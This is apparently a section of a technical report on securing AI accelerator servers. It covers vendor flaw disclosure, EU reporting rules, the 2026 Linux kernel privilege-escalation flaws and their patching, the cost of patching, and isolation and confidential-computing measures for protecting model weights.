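The table shows what a buyer can expect from each vendor. A dash means the buyer should ask for an end date in writing. AWS's Neuron is the software for Amazon's own AI chips, which customers mostly rent in Amazon's cloud. Max and Flex are Intel's data-centre GPUs, which use different software from Gaudi.

| Vendor | How it announces flaws | How long support lasts | Where the kernel driver comes from |
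|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Bulletins with a fixed version for each driver branch | Depends on the driver branch | NVIDIA, with public source code |
| AMD Instinct | Bulletins with a fix and a date for each model, often months after the fix | –, and owners of some older cards have to ask AMD's engineers | The official kernel and AMD's own packages |
| Intel Gaudi | Advisories under several product names | – | Intel; the official kernel also has a driver for the older chips |
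| Intel Max and Flex | Advisories by product | Long-term releases for particular Linux versions | Intel's packages |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI | Bulletins that cover many kinds of Qualcomm chip | – | The official kernel |
| Tenstorrent | Code changes in public repositories | – | Tenstorrent, with public source code |
| Huawei Ascend | Advisories that name the driver are hard to find | – | Huawei |
| AWS Neuron | Advisories that name the driver are hard to find | – | AWS |

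A long-term release helps only if it supports the owner's operating system. Intel's support table for Max and Flex lists two families of long-term releases, 2350 and 2523, but only one release in the table, 2350.150, supports Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8.8. A site on that version has to upgrade its operating system before it can install any newer driver. Support for an accelerator on a particular operating system can therefore end years before support for the accelerator itself.

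If a vendor stops work on an open driver, customers can have it repaired as a last resort. A Tenstorrent customer could hire someone to do this, and Viro repaired Gaudi's driver without Intel's help. Customers can't repair signed firmware this way because only the vendor has the signing key. A large customer could ask for a contract that gives it the firmware's source code and a way to sign new versions if the vendor ends support.

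### What the number of advisories measures

A vendor with fewer published flaws can have less secure drivers, because the count leaves out flaws that nobody has found or that the vendor hasn't published. Huawei and AWS would rank above AMD by this count, but the ranking could be wrong. Suppose one driver has 100 flaws, of which people find 30 and the vendor publishes 27. Another has 200, of which people find ten and the vendor publishes four. The second driver would look almost seven times safer despite having twice as many flaws.

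The number of publicly known flaws can depend heavily on what the vendor chooses to publish. AMD's February bulletin lists 15 flaws, eight of them found by AMD's own staff. If AMD had fixed those eight without publishing them, only seven would be publicly known.

The number of CVEs a driver receives also depends on whether it is part of the official Linux kernel. Since 2024, the kernel project has assigned CVE identifiers itself, and it gives one to nearly every fix that might affect security, including driver fixes for which the vendor might never have published a CVE. An out-of-tree driver with the same mistakes gets one only if the vendor or an outside researcher asks for it.

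National rules can also affect what customers learn about flaws. China's 2021 regulations on flaws in network products require companies to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. They also forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. If a Chinese researcher reports a flaw in the Ascend driver to Huawei, Huawei must tell the ministry, but a customer abroad may have to wait for Huawei to publish it and could learn about it well after the Chinese government does.

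The lack of advisories for Ascend and Neuron is little evidence that they have more or fewer flaws than other stacks. Buyers can learn more by asking how many flaws the vendor's own staff found in the past year, when someone last fuzzed the driver, and how customers hear about a fix. A vendor whose staff found no flaws may have written unusually good code, but more often it hasn't looked very hard.

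### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

European law now takes part of this choice away from vendors. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation from 2024, covers most hardware and software that companies sell in the EU, including products from companies based elsewhere. It sets 11 September 2026 as the start of a duty to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer that learns of such a flaw in its product has to:

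- send an early warning within 24 hours;
- send a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- send a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. This duty covers products already on the market, including accelerators that customers bought years ago.

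The duty would have made little difference to most of the flaws in accelerator drivers and firmware described so far, because nobody has reported attacks that use them. AMD could still have kept its firmware flaws to itself for 557 days. The duty is meant for cases like the MegaRAC flaw in BMCs, which attackers exploited. A manufacturer that learned of those attacks today would have a day to send its first warning. But the duty depends on somebody noticing the attack, and few organisations monitor uncommon accelerators closely enough to do so.

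From 11 December 2027, the act will also require manufacturers to provide security fixes for a stated support period, normally at least five years, and to tell customers the end date when they buy the product. Manufacturers must also publish information about a flaw once a fix is available. They can delay this if publishing would be riskier than waiting, but only until users have had a chance to install the fix. AMD would find it hard to justify an 18-month delay under that rule.

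These later duties apply to products that reach the EU market, or that the manufacturer substantially changes, after that date. They will therefore mostly not cover an MI300X or Gaudi 3 that an organisation already owns. For hardware bought before December 2027, a buyer who wants a five-year support period has to negotiate it.

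## The kernel flaws of spring 2026 and what one patch costs

A vendor's fix protects a server only after someone installs it. In spring 2026, a series of flaws in ordinary Linux code showed how difficult that can be. None was in an accelerator driver, but accelerator servers run Linux too, and a new kernel can stop an accelerator driver from working.

### Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine become root. The flaw is in algif_aead, a kernel module (kernel code that Linux can load separately) that lets programs use the kernel's encryption functions. Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), an attacker could write four bytes of their choice into the copy of any file they could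 read. They could become root by altering the copy of a program that runs as root. The file on disk did not change, so tools that check files there for tampering would find nothing.

Containers share these copies with the host, so attackers could also use the flaw to escape from a container, though not from a virtual machine. The flaw's severity score is 7.8, the same as a typical driver flaw's. Any tenant of a shared accelerator server could exploit it, whatever the make of the server's chips. Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, the discoverers' site, lists shared hosts, Kubernetes clusters and sandboxes for AI agents among the machines to patch first.

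CERT gives Linux 4.17 as the first affected version, but Huawei Cloud's *Notice of Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) gives 4.14. A scanner that relies on CERT's number could miss some vulnerable servers.

According to UCLA (2026), the discoverers reported Copy Fail on 23 March, and the fix entered the public kernel source on 1 April. The flaw became public on 29 April, and a working exploit was available within a day. By 30 April there were reports of attacks. SecPod, a security company, reports that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws on 1 May and gave federal agencies until 15 May to patch it.

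The fix was therefore public for 28 days before the announcement, but most owners could not have installed it. ice-ice-bear (2026), a developer's blog, reports that AWS's newest Kubernetes image was still vulnerable on 1 May. The fix had reached that image's kernel series only about ten hours earlier.

Dirty Frag followed a week later. It consists of two flaws in networking modules, CVE-2026-43284 and CVE-2026-43500, and also gives a local user root. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* reports that details came out before the agreed date, so Linux distributions had to hurry out patches. On 8 May Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote that the latest stable kernels fixed CVE-2026-43284 but that no released kernel fixed CVE-2026-43500.

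The third flaw, Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300), became public on 13 May together with an exploit and a patch. Help Net Security's *Fragnesia* quotes Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered Dirty Frag, as saying that the patch for CVE-2026-43284 had "accidentally activated" it. According to Tenable's *Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300)*, the Dirty Frag patches did not fix Fragnesia, but blocking the affected modules protected against both. For a few days, a site that had blocked the modules was therefore safer than one that had only installed the Dirty Frag patches.

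Amazon Linux did not have the third problem because it does not include the module that the Fragnesia exploit uses, according to AWS's bulletin on Fragnesia (2026). Huawei's *Statement on Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (CVE-2026-46300) "Fragnesia" in Linux Kernel* (2026) shows that the company was still investigating its products on 15 May.

### When AWS's accelerator images got the fixes

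On 6 May, a week after Copy Fail became public, AWS published *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), its first bulletin on the flaw, and released a fixed Kubernetes image. AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026), dated 13 May, gives the status of its other products. Trainium and Inferentia are the Amazon chips that use the Neuron software, and HyperPod is a service for training large models on clusters.

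| AWS product | Copy Fail fix on 13 May | Dirty Frag fix on 13 May |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Linux kernels | Available | Available |
| Neuron, Trainium and Inferentia images | Available | Available |
| Kubernetes images | Available | Due by 19 May |
| HyperPod clusters | Due by 15 May | Due by 20 May |

AWS fixed the images for its own chips before its general Kubernetes images, so a non-standard accelerator doesn't always get its fixes last. But Amazon makes the chips, the driver and one of the Linux distributions they run on, so it can test all three together. The owner of a Gaudi server gets these parts from different companies.

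The bulletin also confusingly lists Dirty Frag under CVE-2026-43284 and CVE-2026-31431, although the second identifier belongs to Copy Fail. A team that had already closed its Copy Fail ticket could have thought that half of Dirty Frag was fixed too.

Fixed images existed, but customers still had to start new servers from them, and a new image can change more than the kernel. AWS's *Component Release Notes for Neuron DLAMI* shows that the May 2025 release combined kernel security updates with new versions of the machine-learning frameworks PyTorch and JAX. The February 2026 images for Amazon Linux 2023 left out PyTorch 2.9 and later because of a conflict with a system library, so customers who needed those versions on that operating system could not simply move to the newest image.

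On 13 May, Huawei Cloud was still preparing a fixed release of its current Linux distribution, Huawei Cloud EulerOS 2.0. It had ended support for EulerOS 2.9 and 2.10 and told their users to switch to Huawei Cloud EulerOS 2.0. Fixing the kernel on an Ascend server that runs one of the unsupported versions would mean replacing the operating system and checking that the Ascend driver supports the new one.

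### Blocking modules before a patch arrives

AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026) gives three ways to reduce the risk without a new kernel. An administrator can block the three affected modules (esp4, esp6 and rxrpc) by name. Switching off user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives ordinary accounts extra powers inside an isolated environment, closes one route of attack. The third option is a setting that stops Linux from loading any more modules, but AWS warns that this is "permanent until the next reboot".

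An accelerator driver is normally a module too. If the driver has not loaded when an administrator turns the setting on, the chips stay unusable until the server restarts. This can happen if a service loads the driver late in startup, or if someone has just unloaded it to install an update.

A partly loaded driver is harder to notice. NVIDIA's driver consists of several modules, and the one for unified memory may load only when the first CUDA program starts. If an administrator turns the setting on before then, CUDA programs could fail while a monitoring tool lists every GPU as healthy. An administrator should load the whole driver and run a short job on every chip before turning the setting on. A script that turns it on at each boot has to run after the whole driver loads.

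Blocking the three modules by name avoids this problem and still works after a restart. It isn't suitable for a cluster that uses esp4 or esp6 to encrypt traffic between its servers. It also fails if the distribution has built the code into the kernel. In that case, CERT's alternative for Copy Fail is a boot setting, which requires a restart. Huawei Cloud's instructions for EulerOS block a different module, authencesn.

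Customers of AWS's Kubernetes service blocked the Copy Fail module on all their servers with one command, according to ice-ice-bear. At least one customer also added the block to the configuration for new servers. Without that step, a replacement server would have started with the flaw exposed.

Some distributions offer live patches, which replace the faulty code while the kernel is running. SUSE released one for Copy Fail. A live patch leaves the accelerator driver loaded and the jobs running, so it suits accelerator servers well. The owner still has to install the full kernel update later.

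### How a driver can hold back a kernel update

An out-of-tree driver has to match the kernel it runs in. Some distributions ship a compiled copy of the driver for each kernel version. If the copy for a new kernel is late, the owner has to choose between the kernel fix and a working accelerator.

A user on AlmaLinux's forum describes this situation in *TECHNICAL INCIDENT REPORT NVIDIA Driver / AlmaLinux 9.7 Kernel Incompatibility*. After a routine update, NVIDIA's module failed to load on two successive kernels. The user went back to an older kernel, locked that version and removed the new ones. The server worked again, but the kernel had "no security updates possible" until a matching module became available.

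DKMS, a tool that rebuilds a driver whenever the kernel changes, avoids the wait but can also fail. NVIDIA documents a case in which rebuilding its virtual GPU driver failed because the compiler was the wrong version. AlmaLinux signs its compiled modules with a key it can't give to users, so under Secure Boot an owner who builds the driver locally has to sign it with a different key and make the server accept that key.

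Sometimes a driver compiles but loses a feature. The Ohio Supercomputer Center (OSC) found that newer enterprise kernels no longer offered a function that NVIDIA's proprietary driver relied on to connect network cards directly to GPUs. As OSC's *cuMemHostRegister Fails with CUDA_ERROR_INVALID_VALUE on RHEL 9.6* explains, the replacement is available only to drivers under the kernel's open-source licence. OSC therefore had to move to NVIDIA's open modules. After testing them, it switched in June 2026, during a restart for another kernel flaw.

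Drivers in the official kernel do not need to be rebuilt separately, but a kernel update can change them too. An Ubuntu update in summer 2026 slowed AMD GPUs. According to *AMDGPU performance regression in Kernel 7.0.0-28.28* (2026), Ubuntu told affected users to boot the previous kernel and planned to release a fix in the week of 2 August. Users who followed that advice also lost any security fixes in the newer kernel.

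### Three failed fixes for change_handle

Installing a patch promptly does not help if the patch is wrong. In 2026, kernel developers repeatedly failed to repair change_handle, an ioctl that gives a program's memory buffer a new handle. The ioctl is in code that many graphics and accelerator drivers share, so the flaw was not limited to one vendor's chips.

The original error was a race condition. The buffer briefly had both its old handle and its new one, and Red Hat's *drm* (2026) explains that another thread could close the buffer during that time. The kernel would then delete the buffer and one handle, but the other handle would still point to the freed memory, a use-after-free.

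The first fix was meant to clear the old handle before the swap. But the variable named `handle` held the new handle, so the fix cleared the wrong entry. A second fix added more code but lacked error handling, and a third contained the same confusion over variable names.

On 4 June, Simona Vetter (2026) posted a fourth attempt at a fix in *drm/gem*. She posted it publicly because "we're clearly not good enough to figure this out in private". The original ioctl had gone into the kernel without an automated test, and AMD's testers had reported the bug as fixed when it was not. Her patch therefore also disabled the ioctl until developers had written tests and agreed on the code.

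Within ten minutes, an AI reviewer called Sashiko pointed out that even this version did not recognise one kind of failed lookup. Vetter corrected it, and Sashiko then reported a smaller problem, that the ioctl could return success for a handle that did not exist. Another AI reviewer, based on Claude, judged the same revision correct. Neither mistake could do any harm because the ioctl was disabled.

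Neither the patch nor the CVE record names the feature that needed change_handle. It was most likely AMD's support for checkpoint and restore, which saves a running GPU program so that it can continue later. The evidence is that a restored program needs its buffers to have the same handles as before, and that AMD's developers and testers took part in the repair. If so, most sites lost nothing when the ioctl went away, because training programs normally save their progress in their own files and don't need checkpoint and restore. A site that wanted to pause arbitrary GPU jobs during maintenance may have lost a useful tool.

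CVE-2026-46215, which covers the first fix, became public on 28 May. NVD's *CVE-2026-53145 Detail*, which covers the fourth attempt, followed on 25 June, three weeks after Vetter's public message. It had no severity score from NVD at first. A scanner could have marked CVE-2026-46215 as fixed on a kernel that still had the flaw, and a team that sorts by score could have overlooked the new record.

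### NVIDIA's May 2026 driver fixes

The most serious of the 14 flaws in NVIDIA's May bulletin was CVE-2026-24187, a use-after-free in its Linux driver with a score of 8.8. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026) lists 595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01 as the first fixed versions in three driver branches. CISA knew of no attacks when the record appeared.

Information about the fix spread slowly. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) dates NVIDIA's bulletin to 19 May, although OSG's notice to its members is dated 18 May. The CVE record appeared only on 26 May, so a scanner that depends on CVE records would have been about a week late.

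Linux packages took longer. AWS's *CVE-2026-24197* (2026), which covers another flaw from the same bulletin, shows that Amazon Linux released 17 fixed packages on 8 June, 20 days after the bulletin. They included the driver, CUDA compatibility libraries and the software that manages links between GPUs, so an administrator who updated only the kernel module could have ended up with mismatched parts.

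News coverage could mislead administrators too. TechRadar told Linux users to install 590.48.01 or newer. That version fixed the January flaws, but the CVE record for May does not list it as a fixed version.

OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026) advises members to first patch shared GPU servers and those that run other people's code. That advice is harder to apply to an isolated network. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, someone responsible for a financial customer's servers asked whether patching was mandatory on a network with no outside connection. Dell, which made the servers, had referred the poster to NVIDIA, but the poster had no NVIDIA support licence.

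The CVE record is enough to check most of their inventory.

| Servers | GPUs in each | Installed driver | Status for CVE-2026-24187 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 DSS8440 | 8 A100 | 580.173.02 | Fixed |
| 3 DSS8440 | 8 A100 | 535.261.03 | Needs 535.309.01 |
| 1 R750xa | 4 L40S | 535.129.03 | Needs 535.309.01 |
| 1 R750xa | 4 L40S | 580.173.02 | Fixed |
| 1 R760xa | 4 H100 NVL | 575.57.08 | Branch not listed |
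| 3 R760 | 1 L4 | 580.65.06 | Needs 580.159.03 |
| 1 XE9680 | 8 H100 | 580.173.02 | Fixed |

Seven of the 11 servers needed an update. The server with driver 575.57.08 is the difficult one because the record does not mention its branch. NVIDIA has probably stopped fixing that branch, but a scanner could treat the omission as "unaffected". The owner should plan to move this server to a supported branch, which needs more testing than an update within the same branch.

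How soon to patch depends on who and what can run code inside the isolated network. Exploiting the flaw requires local access but no internet connection. An insider could do it, as could a malicious container image or model file that someone brings in with an approved transfer. Isolation makes it harder to get stolen weights out, but it doesn't stop one user from taking over a server and reading another's data. If only a few trusted people run known code, the fix can probably wait for the next planned transfer. If several groups share the servers, the fix justifies a separate transfer.

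### What one pass costs

Patching itself takes little staff and chip time. Suppose a cluster has 64 servers with eight chips each, and staff update four servers at a time. Each server is out of service for 1.5 hours, including the restart and chip tests. Updating all 16 groups takes 16 × 1.5 = 24 hours and uses 64 × 8 × 1.5 = 768 chip-hours.

Twelve passes a year use 9,216 chip-hours, about 0.2% of the cluster's annual capacity of 4,485,120 chip-hours (512 chips × 8,760 hours). At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the twelve passes cost about $28,000. Even 30 passes a year would use about 0.5% of capacity.

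This calculation assumes that the other 60 servers can keep working, as they can at a site that runs many separate jobs or copies of a model. But a single training run that needs all 64 servers stops for as long as any of them is offline.

| Work on the cluster | Update method | Interruption | Chip-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs | Four servers at a time | 1.5 hours per server | 768 |
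| One training run | Four servers at a time | 24 hours for the whole run | 12,288 |
| One training run | All servers at once | 1.5 hours for the whole run | 768 |

The figure in the last row applies if the run saves its progress just before it stops. If the run saves once an hour and stops without warning, it loses another half hour of work on average, or 256 chip-hours. A large training run therefore loses far fewer chip-hours when everything is updated at once, but a faulty update then stops the whole cluster. Trying the update on a few servers first reduces that risk.

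### What actually delays patches

Jobs that can't be interrupted, testing and a shortage of staff delay patching more than lost computing time does. Lost computing time alone wouldn't prevent most clusters from patching every month.

The kernel flaws disrupted research clusters in different ways. Penn State ICDS's *Security Advisory 2026-04-30* (2026) describes an emergency restart for Copy Fail that killed every running job. Norway's national clusters had fixes the same evening, about eight hours after their operator first restricted access, according to Sigma2's *Security incident, copy.fail* (2026). Pingoru's *Georgia Tech IT incident* (2026) reports that Georgia Tech had nearly 2,000 compute nodes to fix and that users had to resubmit interrupted jobs.

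OSC used a slower method in June, when it let jobs finish before restarting its servers to fix a different kernel flaw, CVE-2026-23111. OSC's *Rolling Reboot for Security Fix* (2026) reports that running jobs were not affected, but six days later 29 servers still had not been restarted. A site that lets every job finish may leave a server vulnerable for as long as its longest permitted job can run.

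In July, the University of Tartu in Estonia responded to two more kernel flaws with a compromise. It closed its login servers and accepted no new jobs but let existing ones continue, according to Pingoru's *UTHPC incident* (2026). This kept new attackers out, but code already running on the cluster could still have exploited the flaws. The incident lasted just over 18 hours.

Testing takes time because an update may not fail until the servers run real workloads. The Institute of Science Tokyo updated its GPU driver during summer maintenance, and GPUs on several servers then went into an error state. According to Science Tokyo's *Emergency Maintainance of Compute Nodes (2026-09-07, Completed)* (2026), staff restored the old driver, interrupting running jobs a second time. If the new driver contained security fixes, the rollback removed them.

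Some sites combine updates to save effort. Clemson University's *Spring 2026 Maintenance is Complete!* (2026) lists the Copy Fail fix, stopgaps for Dirty Frag, a new NVIDIA driver branch and a new version of the job scheduler in one maintenance period. This reduces interruptions, but if something breaks, staff have more possible causes to check.

The work of patching may depend more on the number of version combinations than on the number of servers. The financial customer's 11 servers had five different driver versions, and each could behave differently with a new kernel. Suppose an engineer needs two days to test one combination of kernel, driver, firmware and runtime. With monthly updates, one combination takes 24 working days a year. Adding AMD and Gaudi servers to an NVIDIA cluster means at least three combinations, or 72 days. A small non-standard cluster needs almost as much testing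 as a large one, so its cost per chip is much higher.

An organisation can reduce this work by keeping all servers with the same accelerator model on one tested combination. It can also keep a spare server for each model, so that testing starts on the day a fix appears. For the cluster in the example, a spare eight-chip server would add about 1.6% to the chip count, roughly eight times the capacity that monthly patching uses. The spare could still be worthwhile if it shortens exposure by a week for every urgent flaw.

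### Flaws found with AI

AI tools helped people find both Copy Fail and Fragnesia. Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found Copy Fail with Xint Code, an AI tool that searches source code for flaws. The company that sells Xint Code claims that the search took about an hour and also revealed other serious bugs, but that hour does not include the human work of choosing where to look and confirming the result. Still, the flaw had been in Linux since 2017 without anyone reporting it. William Bowling found Fragnesia with an AI auditing tool from another company, Zellic.

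This could change which accelerator drivers get tested. Unlike a fuzzer, a tool that reads source code can look for suspicious code without a chip or recordings from one, although someone may need a chip to confirm a flaw. An attacker could search the public drivers for Gaudi or Tenstorrent without buying a card. Vendors and customers can do the same, and a customer who checks a new driver before installing it may find a flaw before an attacker does.

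The 2026 cases also show that owners may have little time between a fix and an exploit. The Copy Fail exploit came out 28 days after the public source change, but before many owners had a fixed package. Details of Dirty Frag were public before any released kernel fixed CVE-2026-43500. Fragnesia's patch and exploit appeared on the same day.

Three cases are too few to show how quickly attackers usually turn a patch into an exploit. In two of them, the discoverers published the exploit themselves, so attackers did not have to work it out from the patch. But even a site that installs every fix within a day would have been exposed to all three flaws for some time.

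## Isolation for the time when a flaw is known and not yet fixed

Until a working fix is available, an owner can limit what an attacker gains from a flaw by putting another barrier between the flawed component and anything worth stealing. Every barrier relies on some other component, so the right choice depends on which layer has the flaw.

| Measure | What may be flawed | What must still work | Accelerators |
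|---|---|---|---|
| One tenant per server | Driver, container toolkit, device plugin | Network separation, BMC, clean-up between tenants | All |
| Whole chip in a virtual machine | The driver, which runs in the guest | Hypervisor, IOMMU, chip firmware | Most plug-in cards in principle, if the vendor supports it |
| One chip split between virtual machines | The guest's driver | All of the above, plus the vendor's host driver | Some NVIDIA and AMD data-centre GPUs; ask other vendors |
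| Sandbox that filters ioctls | Driver functions that the filter blocks | Driver functions that it allows, chip firmware | NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs with gVisor |
| Confidential computing | Host kernel and hypervisor | Guest software, processor and chip firmware | NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell; ask other vendors |
| Outbound limit | Everything on the server | The network equipment that enforces it | All |

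### Whole servers and whole chips

Giving each tenant a whole server is the simplest barrier. A driver flaw then gives a tenant control of a machine that holds only that tenant's models. Programs run at full speed, but a tenant who needs two chips of an eight-chip server leaves six idle. An organisation without outside customers can do the same with its own work by keeping untrusted images and AI agents' code off the servers that hold private weights. Before a server goes to another tenant, its owner has to erase the disks, cut the power and check the firmware and BMC accounts, because the last tenant may have had root access.

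Device passthrough, which gives a whole chip to one virtual machine, keeps the vendor's driver and its flaws inside the guest. The last stage of *GPUBreach*, for example, should not get beyond the guest. Each guest can also have its own driver version, so one team can install a fix while another is still testing it.

Passthrough still relies on the chip itself, as AMD's JPEG flaw on the MI300X showed. A guest can send its chip any command that the driver can, perhaps including a firmware update, so the owner should check the firmware before giving the chip to someone else. If the chips on a board are directly linked, the owner also has to make sure that guests can't use those links to reach another guest's chip.

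The computing still happens on the chip, so passthrough should usually reduce speed only slightly. The slowdown depends on how the host assigns memory and processor cores, so owners should measure it with their own models.

Splitting one chip between several guests saves hardware, but it puts a privileged vendor driver back on the host, such as NVIDIA's virtual GPU manager, which had a use-after-free flaw in January 2026. If someone discloses such a flaw before a fix exists, the owner can go back to giving each guest a whole chip. Seven guests that shared one chip would then need seven chips or have to take turns. That loss of capacity will probably matter more than any difference in speed.

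### Filtering ioctls

gVisor is an open-source sandbox that runs its own small kernel, in user space, between a container and Linux. It handles most system calls itself, so many flaws in the host's kernel are out of the container's reach. It would probably have stopped Copy Fail, because the container's requests for encryption would never have reached the faulty Linux module.

A GPU program still has to reach the real driver. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes a proxy that copies each ioctl's parameters and forwards the call only if it is on a list of allowed calls. The developers built this list by running many GPU programs and recording which ioctls they used. By default the proxy allows compute and management functions, and an administrator must enable graphics or video.

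This stops programs from reaching flaws in the driver functions that the list leaves out. Flaws in how NVIDIA's driver handles the listed ioctls are still exploitable, and the proxy doesn't check the memory that the chip reads and writes directly. It also gives programs access to unified memory, which *GPUBreach* depends on. A proposed change to gVisor describes two more gaps, in which the proxy forwarded some commands for the GPU's firmware without checking their contents. The equivalent proxy for Google's TPUs checks every ioctl.

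gVisor's developers call the slowdown negligible for work that keeps the GPU busy. This is plausible, since the proxy forwards calls and does not imitate the driver, but programs that make many other system calls may slow down more.

The greater drawback may be that an owner who needs an urgent driver fix may have to wait for gVisor to support it. NVIDIA can change the layout of its ioctls in any release, so gVisor accepts only specific driver versions, and its list follows the versions that Google's Kubernetes service offers. gVisor's proxy also has no integration yet with NVIDIA's own Kubernetes device plugin and works only with the older mode of NVIDIA's container runtime, so NVIDIA's container toolkit still needs patching.

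Owners of AMD or Gaudi chips can build a simpler filter with seccomp, a Linux feature that blocks chosen system calls. They can record which ioctls their normal programs make on a test server, then block the rest. Seccomp can check an ioctl's number but not the data it points to, so it can't block malformed requests to a function without blocking the valid ones too. Such a block would have kept containers from reaching the change_handle flaw while kernel developers tried to fix it.

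### How confidential computing protects weights

The measures so far keep tenants apart, but root on the host can still read everything. Confidential computing is meant to protect a virtual machine even from the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for AI models. On an accelerator with its own support for confidential computing, it works roughly as follows:

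1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a separate key service. The server stores only the encrypted file.
2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine. The main processor encrypts the guest's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has.
3. The guest sends the key service an attestation of the software it is running, together with a temporary public key.
4. The key service compares the attestation with a list of approved software. If it matches, the service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and returns it.
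5. The guest decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the journey to the accelerator, and sends them. The accelerator decrypts them in its own memory, which the host can't read.

The guest should also check the accelerator's attestation before sending it anything. Debugging and profiling functions have to be off, since they could reveal the weights.

The key service becomes the most valuable target. If an administrator can edit its rules, someone who steals that administrator's account can approve their own machine. An organisation with its own servers could put the service on a separate machine with different administrators. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the service offline except when a server has to load the weights.

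### The cost in speed

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4–8% throughput loss on NVIDIA's H100, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same trend on the H200.

The most detailed figures are for the newer B200. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work on one server with protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in showing low overhead, but they also publish the bad results.

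| Work on B200 GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard software | 35–39% |
| One GPU, patched and well configured | Under 1% |
| Large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Large model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| The same on eight GPUs, with short answers | About 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The large difference between the first two rows comes mainly from software. Protection raised the time needed to give the GPU one piece of work from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, because the command travels over an encrypted channel. In a test with about 181 such commands per step, each step took 2.41 times as long with protection, but only 1.04 times as long when the program recorded the commands in advance and submitted them together. Standard serving software also waited for each token to come back from the GPU, and a patch removed that wait.

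With several GPUs, the remaining slowdown comes from encrypting the data they exchange. GPUs exchange a lot of data during training, and one training setup that used 8-bit numbers took 24% longer.

Both sides of the comparison ran in virtual machines, so these figures leave out the ordinary overhead of virtualisation. They also cover only one server. In confidential mode, network cards can't read GPU memory directly, so a model spread over several servers will probably lose more performance, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure this. Sites that often switch models also have reason to test how long swapping takes. According to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), earlier work found that swapping was slower with protection on.

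### Support on other accelerators

All of these GPU measurements are from NVIDIA hardware. Product names can mislead buyers of other chips. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX create confidential virtual machines, but they are features of the companies' CPUs. A server with TDX and eight Gaudi cards can protect the guest's memory without protecting what happens on the cards.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback for accelerators that lack built-in support for confidential computing. The operator attaches the chip to a confidential virtual machine and lets only that machine use it. They warn that this is "not airtight", because the model weights travel to the chip unencrypted. An attacker with root access to the host might read them on the way. The chip also needs its own memory isolation and a way to switch off its debugging functions.

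A buyer of Instinct, Gaudi, Ascend, Tenstorrent or Qualcomm hardware should therefore ask whether the exact model encrypts its link to the processor, isolates its memory from the host, and can attest to both. The buyer should also ask about TDISP, a standard for connecting a device directly and securely to a confidential guest. Asad and Grunseid say that even their NVIDIA system did not have it yet.

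While waiting for a driver fix, an owner could run a small, sensitive model on a CPU instead of an accelerator. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters lost less than 10% of their throughput on protected Intel CPUs, compared with the same CPUs unprotected. An accelerator would normally be much faster than a CPU, with or without protection.

### What confidential computing leaves open

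The guest contains the decrypted weights, the inference server and the accelerator's driver. A flaw in the inference server exposes the weights just as it would on an ordinary machine, and another program in the same guest can exploit a flaw in the driver.

Attestation doesn't help while a flaw in the guest's software has no fix, because the flawed version is still the approved one. If the key service rejected it, the model could not start. Once a fix exists, someone has to remove the old version from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker who controls the host can start the old guest, get the key and exploit the known flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

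The firmware on the processor and accelerator must also be secure, because it enforces the isolation and contributes to the attestation. Encrypting the guest's memory provides little protection if an attacker takes over the accelerator's security processor.

Physical attacks are another gap. In 2025, academic teams published three attacks on protected server memory: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three required someone to insert a cheap device between the processor and a memory module. TEE.fail worked on servers with current DDR5 memory and recovered keys used for attestation. With such a key, an attacker could forge a statement that an unprotected machine is a confidential one, and a key service that accepts the statement would send that machine the key that decrypts the model weights. Organisations that run their own servers control who enters the server room, but insiders and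 technicians may still have the access these attacks require.

### Designs from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposes keeping model weights encrypted until they reach the GPU and letting only an authorised group of GPUs decrypt them. OpenAI called the technology "nascent" and expected it to have flaws, as equivalent CPU features had. The post calls for investment and doesn't describe a working system.

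A month later, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) reported that the company's research clusters blocked outbound traffic except to listed destinations, that several people had to approve access to weights, and that some higher-risk tasks ran in gVisor.

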